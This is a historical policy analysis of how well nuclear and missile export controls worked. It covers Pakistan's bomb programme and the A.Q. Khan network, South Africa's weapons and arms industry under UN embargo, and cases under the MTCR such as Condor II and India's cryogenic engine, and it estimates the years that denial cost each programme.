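As governments became more alert, Pakistani buyers changed their methods. The journalist Mark Hibbs reported that Khan's laboratory hid prohibited parts in larger orders of "junk", either to disguise them or to overwhelm the officials checking them (Arms Control Wonk, *The A.Q. Khan network*). Other purchases travelled through third countries. In 2003 a dealer in South Africa bought American laboratory instruments and re-exported them to Pakistan (Kerr, *New Details Emerge on Pakistani Networks*). The dealer also sent 66 electronic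 triggers there through the United Arab Emirates, but American officials had learned of the order and persuaded the manufacturer to disable them first. Transshipment still worked almost thirty years after Pakistan's first purchases, but it had become riskier.

Officials at the time disagreed about what the denials had achieved. An American intelligence report in January 1979 said export controls could only "marginally complicate" the programme, because Pakistan had probably acquired all the critical technology already. In August 1981 an official at the US arms control agency called the campaign "relatively successful", especially against enrichment. He listed sales it had stopped, including one of French centrifuge parts, though 1,000 of those parts had already gone through. He was assessing his own agency's work, but his claim was modest. The campaign aimed to make Pakistan manufacture things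 it would rather have bought, and it evidently succeeded in some cases.

### The cost in years, route by route

The plutonium route depended on the French reprocessing plant. In August 1974 American intelligence thought that Pakistan could not have a bomb before 1980, even with extensive foreign help. In December 1975 it moved the earliest date to 1978, if Pakistan had a reprocessing plant. France had second thoughts and offered to alter the plant so that its product would be useless for weapons. General Zia ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in 1977, refused, which convinced the French that he wanted a bomb. They cancelled the contract in 1978 and left a partly built shell.

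Pakistan used French technology to build a much smaller reprocessing plant near Rawalpindi, but it was not working in 1984, according to MERIP's *Pakistan's Nuclear Fix* (1986). Pakistan also lacked used fuel that it could reprocess there, because its only power reactor was under international inspection. A new reactor at Khushab, which FAS, an American scientists' organisation, says Pakistan built with Chinese help, ended the shortage in 1998. The refusal therefore delayed the plutonium route by at most 18 to 20 years, counting from 1978 or 1980. This is a maximum because Pakistan had less reason to hurry once its uranium plant was working.

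The best benchmark for uranium is an American forecast from January 1979 that Pakistan could test a uranium bomb by 1983, though 1984 was "more likely". The forecasters thought export controls would make little difference, so their dates roughly approximate T(free sale), when Pakistan could have had a bomb if suppliers had sold to it freely. If Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb between 1984 and 1986, the delay was at most three years, and there may have been none.

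Pakistan caused some of that delay itself. Breivik and Toft describe political pressure for quick results, which led engineers to take shortcuts, and centrifuges then broke down and had to be replaced. The enrichment laboratory and the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission were also bitter rivals, and *The Battle of the Khans* (Krepon 2012) recounts how Zia played their leaders off against each other. But the engineers also faced technical problems that they could not pay anyone to solve, whereas a Urenco customer could have called the manufacturer for help.

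Pakistan needed only one of the two routes for its first bomb:

T(first bomb) = the earlier of T(plutonium) and T(uranium)

| Milestone | With free sales | Under denial | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium in quantity | 1978–80 at the earliest | 1998 | At most 18–20 years |
| Uranium for a bomb | 1983–84 | 1984–86 | 0–3 years |
| First bomb by either route | 1978–80 at the earliest | 1984–86 | At most 4–8 years |

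Because Pakistan had the uranium route, a two-decade refusal delayed its first bomb by eight years at most. Even that is probably too high, because 1978 and 1980 were the earliest dates that analysts thought possible. To meet them, the French would have had to finish the plant on time, and Pakistan would have had to take fuel from an inspected reactor without being stopped. A delay of about two to five years seems more likely, though this is a judgement and no source gives such a figure.

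Pakistan also limited the delay by starting early. It began buying centrifuge parts three years before France cancelled the reprocessing plant, although MERIP describes enrichment as an "end run" around the embargo on reprocessing. If Pakistan had waited for the cancellation and then worked at the same pace, it would have reached a bomb in 1987–89.

### Chinese help and American forbearance

China, which did not join the Nuclear Suppliers Group until 2004, was Pakistan's most important secondary supplier. Their nuclear exchange began in September 1976, when Khan met Chinese nuclear officials while attending Mao Zedong's funeral, according to Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009). Pakistan shared its stolen enrichment technology, which was ahead of China's, and in return received uranium to feed its centrifuges. NTI also lists warhead designs and highly enriched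 uranium among China's contributions. Chinese technicians worked at Kahuta in the early 1980s.

This help probably saved Pakistan years of work on the weapon itself and gave it some protection against problems at Kahuta. The dates in the table therefore reflect a leaky embargo, and a complete one would have caused a longer delay. The suppliers did not expect China to help. In November 1978 the State Department wrote that it did not believe China would help Pakistan towards a nuclear capability.

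The United States, meanwhile, became less willing to punish Pakistan. It had cut off aid in 1977 over the French plant, restored it in 1978 and cut it again in April 1979 over enrichment. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States came to rely on Pakistan to pass aid to the Afghan resistance. From 1981 to 1989, it waived the sanctions that US law required.

Washington continued to complain. In July 1982 a presidential envoy told Zia that the United States had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistani purchasing, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Two years later Reagan wrote to Zia asking him to enrich uranium to no more than 5 percent, a level suitable for power stations but not for bombs. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) shows that the head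 of the arms control agency wanted the letter to threaten an end to aid. The letter made no explicit threat to do so, and Zia's reply ignored the 5 percent limit.

Smugglers also benefited. In 1984 customs agents in Houston arrested a Pakistani, Nazir Ahmed Vaid, for trying to smuggle out electronic switches that can be used in nuclear weapons. After a plea bargain, his only penalty was deportation. A senior arms control official conceded that the State Department might have held back for fear of upsetting Pakistan, although its lawyers had asked for a full prosecution. When another Pakistani buyer was arrested in 1987, the White House again put the Afghan war ahead of sanctions, according to the National Security Archive (2013).

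Washington's decision to give up the threat of punishment probably affected the date of the bomb less than Chinese help did. Pakistan already had most of its technology eleven months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Washington still asked other governments to block sales in the 1980s. The American ambassador had concluded in March 1979 that no outside pressure would persuade Pakistan to stop. He may have been right, but South Korea and Taiwan did give way to American threats, and Washington never threatened Pakistan in the same way after 1979.

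### From buyer to seller

In the mid-1980s Khan's laboratory moved to a faster centrifuge and was left with a surplus of the old model. At about the same time, Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. He sold the excess through many of the same dealers who had supplied him. The embargo had forced Pakistan to build a purchasing network, and the network's members now had expertise that other embargoed countries would pay for.

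Iran became the network's first major customer in 1987, when it bought designs and sample centrifuges. In 1994 and 1995 it bought two containers of Pakistan's surplus centrifuges for about $3 million. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, judge that this help let Iran skip many difficult research steps. International inspectors first saw Iran's centrifuges in February 2003, sixteen years after the first sale. Iran hid its work, so it may have made progress well before then, but buying the designs did not bring a quick result.

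In 1990 an intermediary offered Iraq a bomb design and help with enrichment. Iraqi officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample, but the Gulf War began before the offer led to anything. North Korea received centrifuge technology, possibly in exchange for missiles, though little is known about the deal.

Blackford argues that the network's existence is evidence that controls had worked to some degree. Otherwise, Iran and Libya could have bought from established suppliers, none of which had exported a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant since the 1970s. This is a fair point about the official market. But each customer could become a supplier, as Pakistan had, so controls that only partly succeeded in the 1970s were harder to maintain in the 1990s.

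### Libya's unfinished plant

Libya placed the largest order. In 1997 it bought 20 assembled centrifuges of the old model and components for 200 more. It then ordered 10,000 of the newer model, along with a workshop for making replacements and additional machines. At about 100 parts each, the 10,000 centrifuges required roughly a million. The network also supplied bomb drawings of Chinese origin and reportedly earned more than $100 million from Libya.

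Khan's associates had the parts made in several countries. A Malaysian engineering company signed a $13 million contract for 25,000 components. It said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. Front companies in Dubai received the goods and sent them on. Much of the equipment for the workshop was not on any control list, but it was good enough because the network also supplied manufacturing instructions.

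By December 2003, six years after the first delivery, Libya had no working enrichment plant. Its main order was for a newer centrifuge model, and it had not received enough parts from that order to assemble one complete machine. Libya said it had done nothing with the bomb drawings.

Libya's first purchase, 20 finished machines and parts for 200 more, should have been enough for a pilot plant, which suggests that Libya lacked the ability to use what it had bought. Pakistan had started with less, but it had Khan, who had worked with the technology, and engineers who had trained in Europe and America. Libya's larger order is weaker evidence, because key parts never arrived. Albright and Hinderstein thought that Libya could have been producing significant amounts of highly enriched uranium by the late 2000s if nobody had exposed the network, which had promised continuing technical help. Buying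 parts was not enough for Libya to succeed within six years, but it might have succeeded with more time.

Sabotage may also have played a part. James Lawler, a former CIA officer who led operations against the network, described setting up companies that pretended to sell nuclear technology and delivered faulty goods. He said in an interview reported in NDTV's *Ex CIA Spy Reveals How Nuclear Scientist Had Pak Generals* that the agency made sure "things would constantly break and not work." He did not say how much of Libya's equipment this affected, but CIA sabotage may have caused some failures that look like incompetence.

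### Exposure and punishment

In October 2003, American, British, German and Italian authorities diverted a German ship, the BBC China, to Italy on its way to Libya. It was carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges. Libya renounced its weapons programme in December and gave inspectors a detailed account of its purchases. The search of the ship had missed another container of centrifuge parts, which Libya itself reported after it arrived in March 2004.

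Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004 and said he had acted alone. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him and put him under house arrest, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him. Many experts doubt that he acted without official knowledge. Lawler said that some generals were on Khan's payroll but that this did not make the sales state policy.

Few others were punished severely. By early 2007, according to Breivik and Toft, about fifteen people in eight countries had been charged with breaking export laws, and sentences ranged from fines to seven years in prison. Pakistan questioned about twenty people and prosecuted none. A Dutch court had sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but the conviction was overturned because he had not been properly served with a summons.

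Such penalties gave suppliers little reason to ask questions. *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (Perkovich, 2006) discusses the journalist Steve Coll's interviews with several of them. One was a Swiss engineer in South Africa who allegedly worked on the Libyan order and was three years from retirement. He said he would probably have lost his job and part of his pension if he had reported his suspicions. Any system that relies on exporters to report themselves depends on people who may lose their livelihoods by doing so.

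Khan had been selling for sixteen years when the ship was seized. In his November 2025 interview with the Indian news agency ANI, Lawler admitted, "We were very slow." The CIA had followed Khan's purchases since the 1970s but did not imagine that he would start selling. Lawler blamed a shortage of resources and competing crises, and said that stopping such trade became a priority only in the 1990s. Even then, no more than ten officers at headquarters worked on the network full-time.

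## South Africa's nuclear weapons and arms industry under embargo

South Africa, like Pakistan, made its bombs from enriched uranium. But it developed its own enrichment process and started building the plant three years before suppliers published their first common list. It also faced a UN embargo on conventional weapons because of apartheid, its system of white minority rule. South Africa built nuclear weapons with little delay but could not replace its ageing fighter aircraft.

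### American training and a South African plant

The United States gave South Africa much of its start in nuclear technology. Under a 1957 agreement, it trained South African scientists and supplied a research reactor, SAFARI-1, along with its fuel. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (Pabian 1995), a study by an analyst at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, quotes the programme's founder, A.J. Roux, who in 1976 credited the country's progress "in large measure" to American training and assistance. European countries also trained South Africans.

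Members of the African National Congress (ANC), the main anti-apartheid movement, often claimed the enrichment process was German. David Albright, who interviewed participants for the Institute for Science and International Security, thought Germany's role had been exaggerated. South Africa imported valves, instruments and a little uranium feed from France, but its scientists spent years solving the main problems themselves.

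The dates below come mainly from a 1995 lecture by Waldo Stumpf, who ran the state Atomic Energy Corporation; the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), which reports what inspectors found after the programme ended; and a chronology by Barletta and Ellington, *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1999).

| Date | South Africa's programme | Suppliers' response |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | SAFARI-1 starts up | United States supplies reactor and fuel |
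| 1971 | Construction of enrichment plant begins; minister approves secret research on nuclear explosives | |
| 1974 | Prime minister approves building an explosive | First trigger list; United States agrees to enrich fuel for the Koeberg power station |
| 1975–76 | | United States stops fuel for SAFARI-1 |
| 1977 | Enrichment plant fully running in March; first device ready by mid-year, without its uranium | UN arms embargo in November |
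| 1978 | First highly enriched uranium in January | New American law blocks fuel for Koeberg |
| 1979 | First complete device in November | |
| 1982 | First device that an aircraft could carry | |
| 1987 | First fully tested production model in August | |
| 1989 | Government stops production in November, with six devices complete | |
| 1991 | Dismantling ends; South Africa joins the NPT | |

The uranium produced in 1978 was slightly below the grade normally used in weapons, but South Africa put it into the first device anyway.

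The sources disagree about when the programme became military. South Africa first described it as research into explosives for mining. The IAEA and F.W. de Klerk, the president who ended the programme, said South Africa decided to build a deterrent in 1974, but Stumpf dated the decision to 1977.

The programme was small. Stumpf put its total cost at less than 680 million rand, about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. Armscor, the state arms company, took over building the weapons in 1979. According to Albright, it had about 100 people on the project in the early 1980s and 300 by 1989, many of them guards and administrators. Its annual budget for the work rose from about 10 million rand to 20–25 million, so most of the total probably went on enriching uranium. Barletta and Ellington put the programme's workforce at about 1,000 people over its whole life, with 400 at its peak.

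### How far denial delayed the bomb

Stumpf argued that the United States lost what little influence it had, and pushed South Africa towards the bomb, by the way it withheld nuclear fuel. It kept South Africa's advance payment for the SAFARI-1 fuel until 1981. It also refused to release uranium that it had already enriched for Koeberg, while insisting that South Africa pay for the work. The Reagan administration made a similar argument when it opposed a complete ban on nuclear trade. It told Congress that the arms and oil embargoes had only spurred South Africa to develop its own capabilities, though at greater cost.

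Both had a motive to make this argument. Stumpf had helped run the programme, and the administration was defending its policy of friendlier relations with Pretoria. The dates also count against its strongest version. When the fuel stopped, South Africa had been building its enrichment plant for about four years and its prime minister had already approved a nuclear explosive, so the cut-off can't have caused either decision. It could have contributed to the choice of a military deterrent if South Africa made that choice in 1977, as Stumpf says, but not if it did so in 1974, as the IAEA says.

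American policy did push South Africa into building a second, much larger enrichment plant to make fuel for Koeberg. Pabian thought the plant would have been unnecessary if the United States had kept to its contract. It reached full production only in 1988 and closed in 1995 because its uranium cost too much. Koeberg did not have to wait for it, because South Africa bought enriched uranium through European brokers, including some intended for a cancelled Swiss power station, and later bought it from China.

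The cut-off may even have slowed the growth of the arsenal, because the original plant had to make fuel for SAFARI-1 as well as uranium for weapons. In 1986 it spent seven months making test fuel for Koeberg when it could have been making bomb material.

The maximum delay to South Africa's first bomb is easier to estimate than in most cases, because the rest of the device was ready before the uranium. If South Africa could have obtained enriched uranium freely, it could have completed the bomb in mid-1977 instead of November 1979. The delay was therefore at most about two and a half years, assuming that the weapons team would not have worked faster if it had already had the uranium.

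The true figure is probably much lower. South Africa built most of the plant while controls were weak, and its programme ended two years before the dual-use list of 1992. Albright found that the enrichment team could not buy everything it wanted abroad and had to develop some parts itself, but he did not estimate how long this took. A later delay was unrelated to suppliers. An accident stopped the plant in August 1979, and South Africa withdrew no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981.

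Denial of supplies had more effect on the later weapons. Armscor chose simple equipment to avoid the attention of Western intelligence agencies, and its staff admitted this sometimes slowed them down. When they got round an export control, they had trouble buying spare parts. But the IAEA attributed the long wait between the 1982 prototype and the 1987 production model largely to safety and security testing.

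Pabian thought that controls might also have kept South Africa from building a more advanced type of weapon before 1990. This is possible, but Armscor officials told Albright that such a weapon had never been a priority and that a decision to build one was still ten years away. Pabian also concluded, with better support, that South Africa could have made its simple weapons even under the controls of 1995, but that strict controls would have seriously hampered it if they had been in place before it built its enrichment plant.

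### Israeli cooperation

Israel was South Africa's most important partner in evading the embargoes, though apparently not in designing its bomb. A South African military document from 1975 recommended acquiring nuclear-armed Jericho missiles. *Israel and the South African Bomb* (Liberman, 2004) found that the document supported earlier accounts of an Israeli offer to sell the missiles and made it more credible that Israel had offered warheads too, though no such sale followed.

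According to the Nuclear Museum, South Africa also traded uranium for a small amount of tritium, which is used in some advanced nuclear weapons. The IAEA found that South Africa stored its tritium for a decade and then used it to make commercial light sources. Albright thought it unlikely that Armscor used Israeli help to develop its nuclear weapons; Israel's help with missiles and aircraft was more important.

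### Fourteen years' warning

In August 1963 the UN Security Council first asked states to stop selling arms to South Africa. In December it extended the request to equipment for making arms, but compliance was voluntary. When the Council called for stricter observance in July 1970, Britain, France and the United States abstained, according to South African History Online's *The UN Security Council condemns all violations of its embargo*. All three had sold, or would sell, military technology to South Africa.

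The government used the time to build up an arms industry. *The making of arms in South Africa* (Dunne, 2006) describes how the government set up an arms production board in 1964. By the mid-1960s, nearly 1,000 private firms were doing some military work. The defence minister, P.W. Botha, toured French and Portuguese arms factories in 1967. The following year the government founded the company that became Armscor, using France's close ties between state and private industry as its model. By the late 1980s Armscor had more than 30,000 employees.

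Most early production was under licence, with a foreign company supplying the design and often the more difficult parts. South African factories built French armoured cars and Italian jet trainers this way. An analyst quoted in Global Issues' *South Africa's Arms Industry Most Advanced in Global South* (2013) said that firms had little reason to develop their own weapons until the embargo became mandatory.

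On 4 November 1977, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 418, which required all states to stop supplying South Africa with weapons, ammunition, military vehicles and spare parts. It banned new manufacturing licences but only called on states to review existing ones "with a view to terminating them". The resolution also banned cooperation on nuclear weapons, but not on civilian reactors, so France could go on building the Koeberg reactors.

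Enforcement was uneven. SIPRI's *UN arms embargo on South Africa* records that the UN Security Council widened the embargo in 1986 to cover some dual-use goods, such as four-wheel-drive vehicles. By then South Africa had been buying under the mandatory embargo for nine years. The CIA's report *South Africa* described Pretoria's effort to evade the controls as large, well organised and well funded. In a 1989 book for SIPRI, Signe Landgren identified France, West Germany, Israel, Italy, Britain and the United States as sources of military technology.

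### Guns and vehicles, but no new fighters

South Africa made its own ammunition, rifles and armoured vehicles, and by 1989 it was nearly self-sufficient in supplying its forces, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

South Africa's best-known weapon, the G5 howitzer, was based on a foreign design. In the late 1970s South Africa obtained long-range shells and gun technology from Space Research Corporation, a company on the US-Canadian border run by the Canadian engineer Gerald Bull. Bull later went to prison in the United States for illegal exports to South Africa. By then this single leak had given Armscor all it needed, because South African factories could do the remaining work. Armscor turned the design into a gun that outranged the Soviet-made artillery South African forces faced in Angola.

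Fighter aircraft were much harder to replace. South Africa's best were French Mirage F1s, which it had bought before the mandatory embargo. With Israeli help it rebuilt its older Mirages as the Cheetah, but these still used French engines. It also started designing its own fighter.

In 1989 the CIA expected Armscor to look for the plans of an existing fighter, probably the Lavi, which Israel had recently cancelled. Even with the plans, Armscor would have struggled to find an engine. The Lavi had used an American one, and only the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China had produced high-performance jet engines. None of them wanted to be seen breaking the embargo. South Africa abandoned its own fighter in the early 1990s, when defence spending was falling and the war in Angola was over.

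South Africa's lack of new fighters hurt it in 1987 and 1988, when it was fighting Angolan and Cuban forces in Angola. Its G5 howitzers did a great deal of damage on the ground, but Cuban and Angolan pilots flew Soviet MiG-23s that outperformed its Mirages. In September 1987 a missile from a MiG-23 badly damaged a Mirage, which crashed on landing. After that the South African air force largely avoided air combat and relied on quick, low-level bombing runs. The MiGs also forced South African gunners to hide during the day.

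The embargo was only one reason for this loss of control in the air. The Mirages flew from distant bases in Namibia, which left them little time over the battlefield. By May 1988 the Cubans had also brought radars and five types of anti-aircraft missile to southern Angola, according to the American diplomat Chester Crocker, whom Pabian quotes. New fighters would have helped but would have faced the same distances and missiles.

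The French air force began receiving the next generation of Mirage in 1984. South Africa still had no equivalent when the UN lifted the embargo in May 1994. If it could otherwise have bought the aircraft by about 1987, the embargo delayed it by at least seven years. This estimate is rough, and a shortage of money would probably have delayed some purchases anyway, but the delay is much longer than the embargo caused for artillery or for the first nuclear device.

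### Missiles and a space launcher

South Africa's rocket programme depended heavily on Israel. Its RSA missile was based on Israel's Jericho, according to TheCollector's *Why Did South Africa Relinquish Its Nuclear Weapons?*. South Africa test-fired a large rocket in July 1989 and described the project as a satellite launcher. Armscor was also considering missiles for its next generation of nuclear weapons, though Albright reports that it had not made a final decision.

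When the government gave up the bomb, it lost its main reason for keeping a nuclear missile. The United States also pressed South Africa over the launcher, imposing sanctions on Armscor in 1991 for its missile trade with Israel. South Africa abandoned the launcher in 1993 and joined the MTCR in 1995. Houwteq, a state-owned company, tried to turn the related satellite work into a civilian business, but Dunne reports that it found no partners and ended the programme in October 1994. American pressure probably hastened the launcher's cancellation, but the project would have been hard to sustain anyway with no military purpose and few customers.

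### The export industry

South Africa's arms exports are sometimes cited as proof that the embargo backfired, and the claim is partly right. The embargo led Armscor to develop weapons it could sell without a foreign licensor's permission. It sold G5 howitzers to Iraq during the 1980s, although the Security Council had asked states in 1984 not to buy South African arms.

But the industry was expensive to create, and Dunne describes its aim as self-sufficiency "irrespective of economic cost". In 1992 the government moved Armscor's factories into a new state company, Denel, which had to look for customers abroad as defence spending fell at home. Denel's exports grew, especially after the embargo ended, but it struggled to become profitable, and in 1992 it was the second-largest recipient of government export subsidies. Once South Africa could buy freely again, the government ordered major weapons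 from foreign suppliers and gave up the aim of self-sufficiency.

The embargo therefore created some exportable products, but not a healthy export business. Some South African engineers also worked for A.Q. Khan's network.

### Why the nuclear programme ended

When de Klerk stopped the nuclear programme in November 1989, it was better supplied than ever. The enrichment plant was producing steadily, Armscor had completed most of its weapons since 1987, and a new laboratory complex was almost finished. The complex and improvements to the old site had cost 36 million rand. Armscor planned to replace all seven weapons in the intended arsenal by 2000.

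Cost had already limited the programme in some ways. In September 1985 P.W. Botha, by then president, capped the arsenal at seven weapons and stopped work on plutonium weapons. An official told Albright that Botha had recognised how quickly the costs could rise.

The larger change was political. South Africa had planned to reveal its weapons if Soviet-backed forces threatened to overwhelm it, hoping that Western governments would then intervene. In December 1988 South Africa signed an agreement with Angola and Cuba for Cuban troops to leave Angola, and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk, who took office in September 1989, also wanted to end apartheid and the country's isolation. He later called the deterrent "superfluous" and an obstacle to better foreign relations. Pabian suspected that the government also did not want a future ANC government, or white extremists, to inherit the bomb, though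 it never admitted this.

Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, drew on dozens of interviews with policymakers and found partial support for explanations of South Africa's nuclear policy based on security, bureaucratic politics and economic incentives. The security threat was remote even when South Africa built the weapons, so its disappearance may not fully explain why the country gave them up. International pressure probably contributed, because de Klerk's government wanted trade and normal relations with other countries. This pressure worked by making the bomb a political liability, at a time when South Africa could still make more.

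## Missile programmes under the Missile Technology Control Regime

In the years after the MTCR began in 1987, several governments gave up rocket programmes. South Africa abandoned its satellite launcher, and Argentina, Egypt and Iraq abandoned a missile they had tried to build together. Other programmes ran late, such as India's, which had to develop a rocket engine that it had arranged to buy. Some went ahead with help from suppliers outside the group, as Pakistan's did with help from China.

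### Condor II

In the 1980s Argentina, Egypt and Iraq worked together on Condor II, a ballistic missile large enough to fall under the MTCR's strictest rules. Western European companies supplied much of the technology. The security scholar Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu notes in Arms Control Today's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, written twenty years after the MTCR began, that Argentina, Iraq and several other countries had acquired missiles or missile technology mostly from the G7 and other Western states. Condor II therefore depended on companies whose governments were about to agree not to sell such technology.

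The project ended in 1990, according to Spector's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (2018). Each partner had its own reasons for leaving. In Argentina, Carlos Menem became president in 1989 and wanted better relations with Washington. Sidhu thinks domestic political change and a calmer region mattered at least as much there as the embargo. Argentina also had something to gain by ending the project, because the United States often made its support for new MTCR members conditional on their giving up large missiles. Argentina joined the MTCR in 1993.

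Egypt was receiving about $2 billion a year in American aid and had made a "cold peace" with Israel, so it had less use for the missile and more to lose by building it. Iraq left to pursue its own missile programme, and dismantling that took the 1991 Gulf War and several years of UN inspections. In December 2002 Iraq gave the UN a list of its foreign suppliers of missile technology, including nine American companies, seven British and one French. Some of those sales may have predated the MTCR, but the list suggests that Iraq had enough suppliers.

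Export controls probably slowed Condor II and made it more expensive, and so easier to give up. The controls alone did not end it, because Iraq faced the same controls and kept working on other missiles. Nobody finished Condor II, so there is no completion date from which to calculate a delay, and neither Spector nor Sidhu says how close it was to working when it ended.

### India's cryogenic engine

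In the 1980s India's space agency, ISRO, began planning a launcher called the GSLV to put heavy communications satellites into high orbits. ISRO wanted a cryogenic engine for the upper stage. Only a few countries could make this type of engine, which burns liquefied gases and needs less fuel for the same work.

*Delayed Technology Transfer to Developing Countries in Strategic Sectors* (Prasad, Jishnu K and Girish Kumar R) gives the fullest account of what followed. The American company General Dynamics offered to supply the technology, but at a price India could not afford. Glavkosmos, a Soviet space-export agency, offered better terms and agreed in January 1991 to supply two engines, with the drawings, documents and materials needed to build more, for 2.35 billion rupees (235 crore).

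The United States objected that the MTCR barred such a sale, whatever the buyer meant to do with the engines. Neither India nor the Soviet Union belonged to the group. In 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up, the Bush administration imposed sanctions on both Glavkosmos and ISRO. Russia was short of money and was discussing its own entry to the MTCR, so Washington had more influence than it would have had a few years earlier. In 1993 Russia agreed to sell engines but not the know-how. Under a new contract, which Prasad and colleagues date to 1994, India received seven finished engines.

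An American company had also offered to supply the technology, so Indian critics could fairly ask why it was dangerous coming from a Russian seller. But the American company would have needed an export licence, and nobody knows whether Washington would have granted one.

The GSLV first flew in April 2001, with a Russian engine, and left its satellite in a lower orbit than planned. India used five more of the Russian engines by December 2010, and two of those flights failed. It tried an engine of its own earlier in 2010, but that failed because of an ignition problem. An Indian engine first worked in flight in January 2014.

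The refusal delayed two milestones by very different amounts. One is the first flight of the launcher, for which India needed only finished engines. It flew about seven years after the new contract. If it would have flown seven years after the old one, it would have done so in 1998:

D(launcher) ≤ 2001 − 1998 = 3 years

This is a maximum because the rest of the rocket may not have been ready by 1998.

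The other milestone is the first successful flight of an Indian-made engine. Prasad and colleagues say that India took around two decades to reach it, but that includes development time India would have needed even with Russian help. An Indian engine could hardly have flown before the launcher did, so the delay was at most 16 years, from 1998 to 2014, and probably much less. The Russian design was hard to reproduce, and India spent a long time perfecting one method of joining metal parts. Indian engineers had received some training in Russia, and ISRO had a stock of Russian engines, which made developing its own less urgent.

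India took 23 years from the original contract to fly its own engine. Any estimate of how much time the missing know-how would have saved is a guess. The refusal delayed the engine by about six years if the drawings and Russian help would have saved a quarter of that time, and by about twelve if they would have saved half.

### A refusal off the military critical path

The MTCR exists to stop missiles, and the refusal did very little to stop India's. India needed the cryogenic engine for its satellite launcher but not for its missiles. It had test-flown its Agni missile, which used other kinds of engine, in 1989, two years before it signed the Glavkosmos contract. Cryogenic fuel is a poor choice for a missile because it has to stay extremely cold and crews cannot easily keep a rocket loaded with it.

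India already had much of what its missiles needed when the regime began in 1987, so its members could no longer withhold that technology. CSIS notes that the United States helped the early space programmes of India, Brazil and Pakistan in the 1950s and 1960s. An American study that Prasad and colleagues cite found that significant parts of both Agni and India's first satellite launcher came from technology imported in the 1960s and 1970s, especially from the United States and West Germany.

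Prasad and colleagues nevertheless argue that the dispute constrained and delayed India's long-range missiles. Their evidence is that India held back from deploying Prithvi, a shorter-range missile, and halted work on Agni for a time. But India did this under diplomatic pressure, not because it lacked an engine. As with its nuclear tests, fear of the consequences seems to have slowed India more than a lack of parts did.

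### Pakistan's Chinese missiles

China was the most important supplier outside the MTCR. In 1988 it sold Saudi Arabia several dozen missiles with a range of about 3,000 kilometres, far beyond the group's 300-kilometre threshold. The outcry helped strengthen the new controls, according to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*. China promised in 1992 to follow the MTCR's guidelines, but it did not accept the stricter version that members adopted the next year.

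Sources disagree about whether Pakistan got two shorter-range Chinese missiles it wanted, the M-11 and the M-9. Spector counts China's decision in 1992 not to transfer them among the MTCR's successes, while Sidhu writes that China shipped both to Pakistan in the early 1990s. Both accounts could be partly right, since China may have promised to stop after making a delivery, or broken its promise. Spector's article also weakens his example by quoting two former American officials, Robert Einhorn and Gary Samore, who wrote that China pledged to halt missile exports in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000, but that Chinese firms kept supplying missile-related technology to Pakistan, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria.

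Pakistan therefore had Chinese help throughout the decade, whether or not it received every missile it wanted. It had tested its own missile, the Hatf II, in 1989. By 2018 it had missiles that could carry nuclear warheads 1,200 kilometres. The MTCR limited Pakistan's choice of sellers and may have raised its costs, but it probably caused little delay while China was willing to help.

According to Spector, American officials said that China was committed to its export controls but could not enforce them across such a large volume of trade. That explanation is more charitable than China's record of broken pledges suggests. Whether or not it is right, a buyer can get a missile part just as soon from a country with weak enforcement as from one that approves the sale.

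| Programme | What suppliers refused | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condor II | Missile technology | Partners gave it up by 1990 | Undefined |
| India's GSLV launcher | Engine know-how; finished engines came later | First flight in 2001 | At most 3 years |
| India's own cryogenic engine | Engine know-how | First successful flight in 2014 | Perhaps 6–12 years, at most 16 |
| India's Agni missile | Nothing it needed from the 1991 deal | First flight in 1989 | None from this refusal |
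| Pakistan's missiles | Western missiles and parts | China helped throughout the 1990s | Probably little |

### Did the regime work?

Spector concluded in 2018 that the spread of missiles able to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons had been suppressed "to a remarkable degree". His main evidence is a count of countries. Ten had both powerful missiles and at least one of these types of weapon. A handful, including Iran, Saudi Arabia and South Korea, had powerful missiles but none of these weapons, and most countries had neither.

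He also lists programmes that ended or shrank. Besides Condor II and South Africa's launcher, Taiwan dropped a satellite launcher in 1990, Brazil ended two missile programmes in the early 1990s, and several Eastern European countries destroyed their Soviet-made missiles. Libya agreed in 2003 to give up its larger missiles but finished doing so only after Muammar Gaddafi's fall in 2011.

Spector concedes that outside events helped in virtually all of these cases, including new leaders, the collapse of the Soviet Union and many governments' desire to join Western institutions. He claims that the MTCR gave diplomats an agreed standard to press for when such opportunities arose. This claim is more modest and easier to believe than his main verdict. A map of missile ownership cannot show how many countries without missiles would have built them if suppliers had been willing to sell.

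Sidhu assessed the MTCR on its aim of limiting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by limiting the missiles that carry them, and called its achievements "minimal at best and dubious at worst". But he accepted that it had played some part in reducing missile programmes, and his overall answer to whether it had worked was "a qualified maybe".

Sidhu's better evidence is about the countries that wanted missiles most. He argues that the MTCR did not significantly slow India, Iran, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan, and Spector names the same five as the regime's most serious setbacks. Taiwan and South Korea gave up ballistic missiles but then developed advanced cruise missiles, so the controls may have affected which missiles they built more than whether they built any.

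Sidhu also thinks the MTCR encouraged some programmes. India officially justified part of its missile work as a way to become less vulnerable to embargoes, and Israel, India and Pakistan all tested missiles within two years of the group's founding. The tests are weak evidence, since a missile that flew in 1988 or 1989 must have been in development before the group was founded in 1987. India's justification is stronger evidence, although a government that wanted missiles anyway would also have found the embargo a useful argument for funding them.

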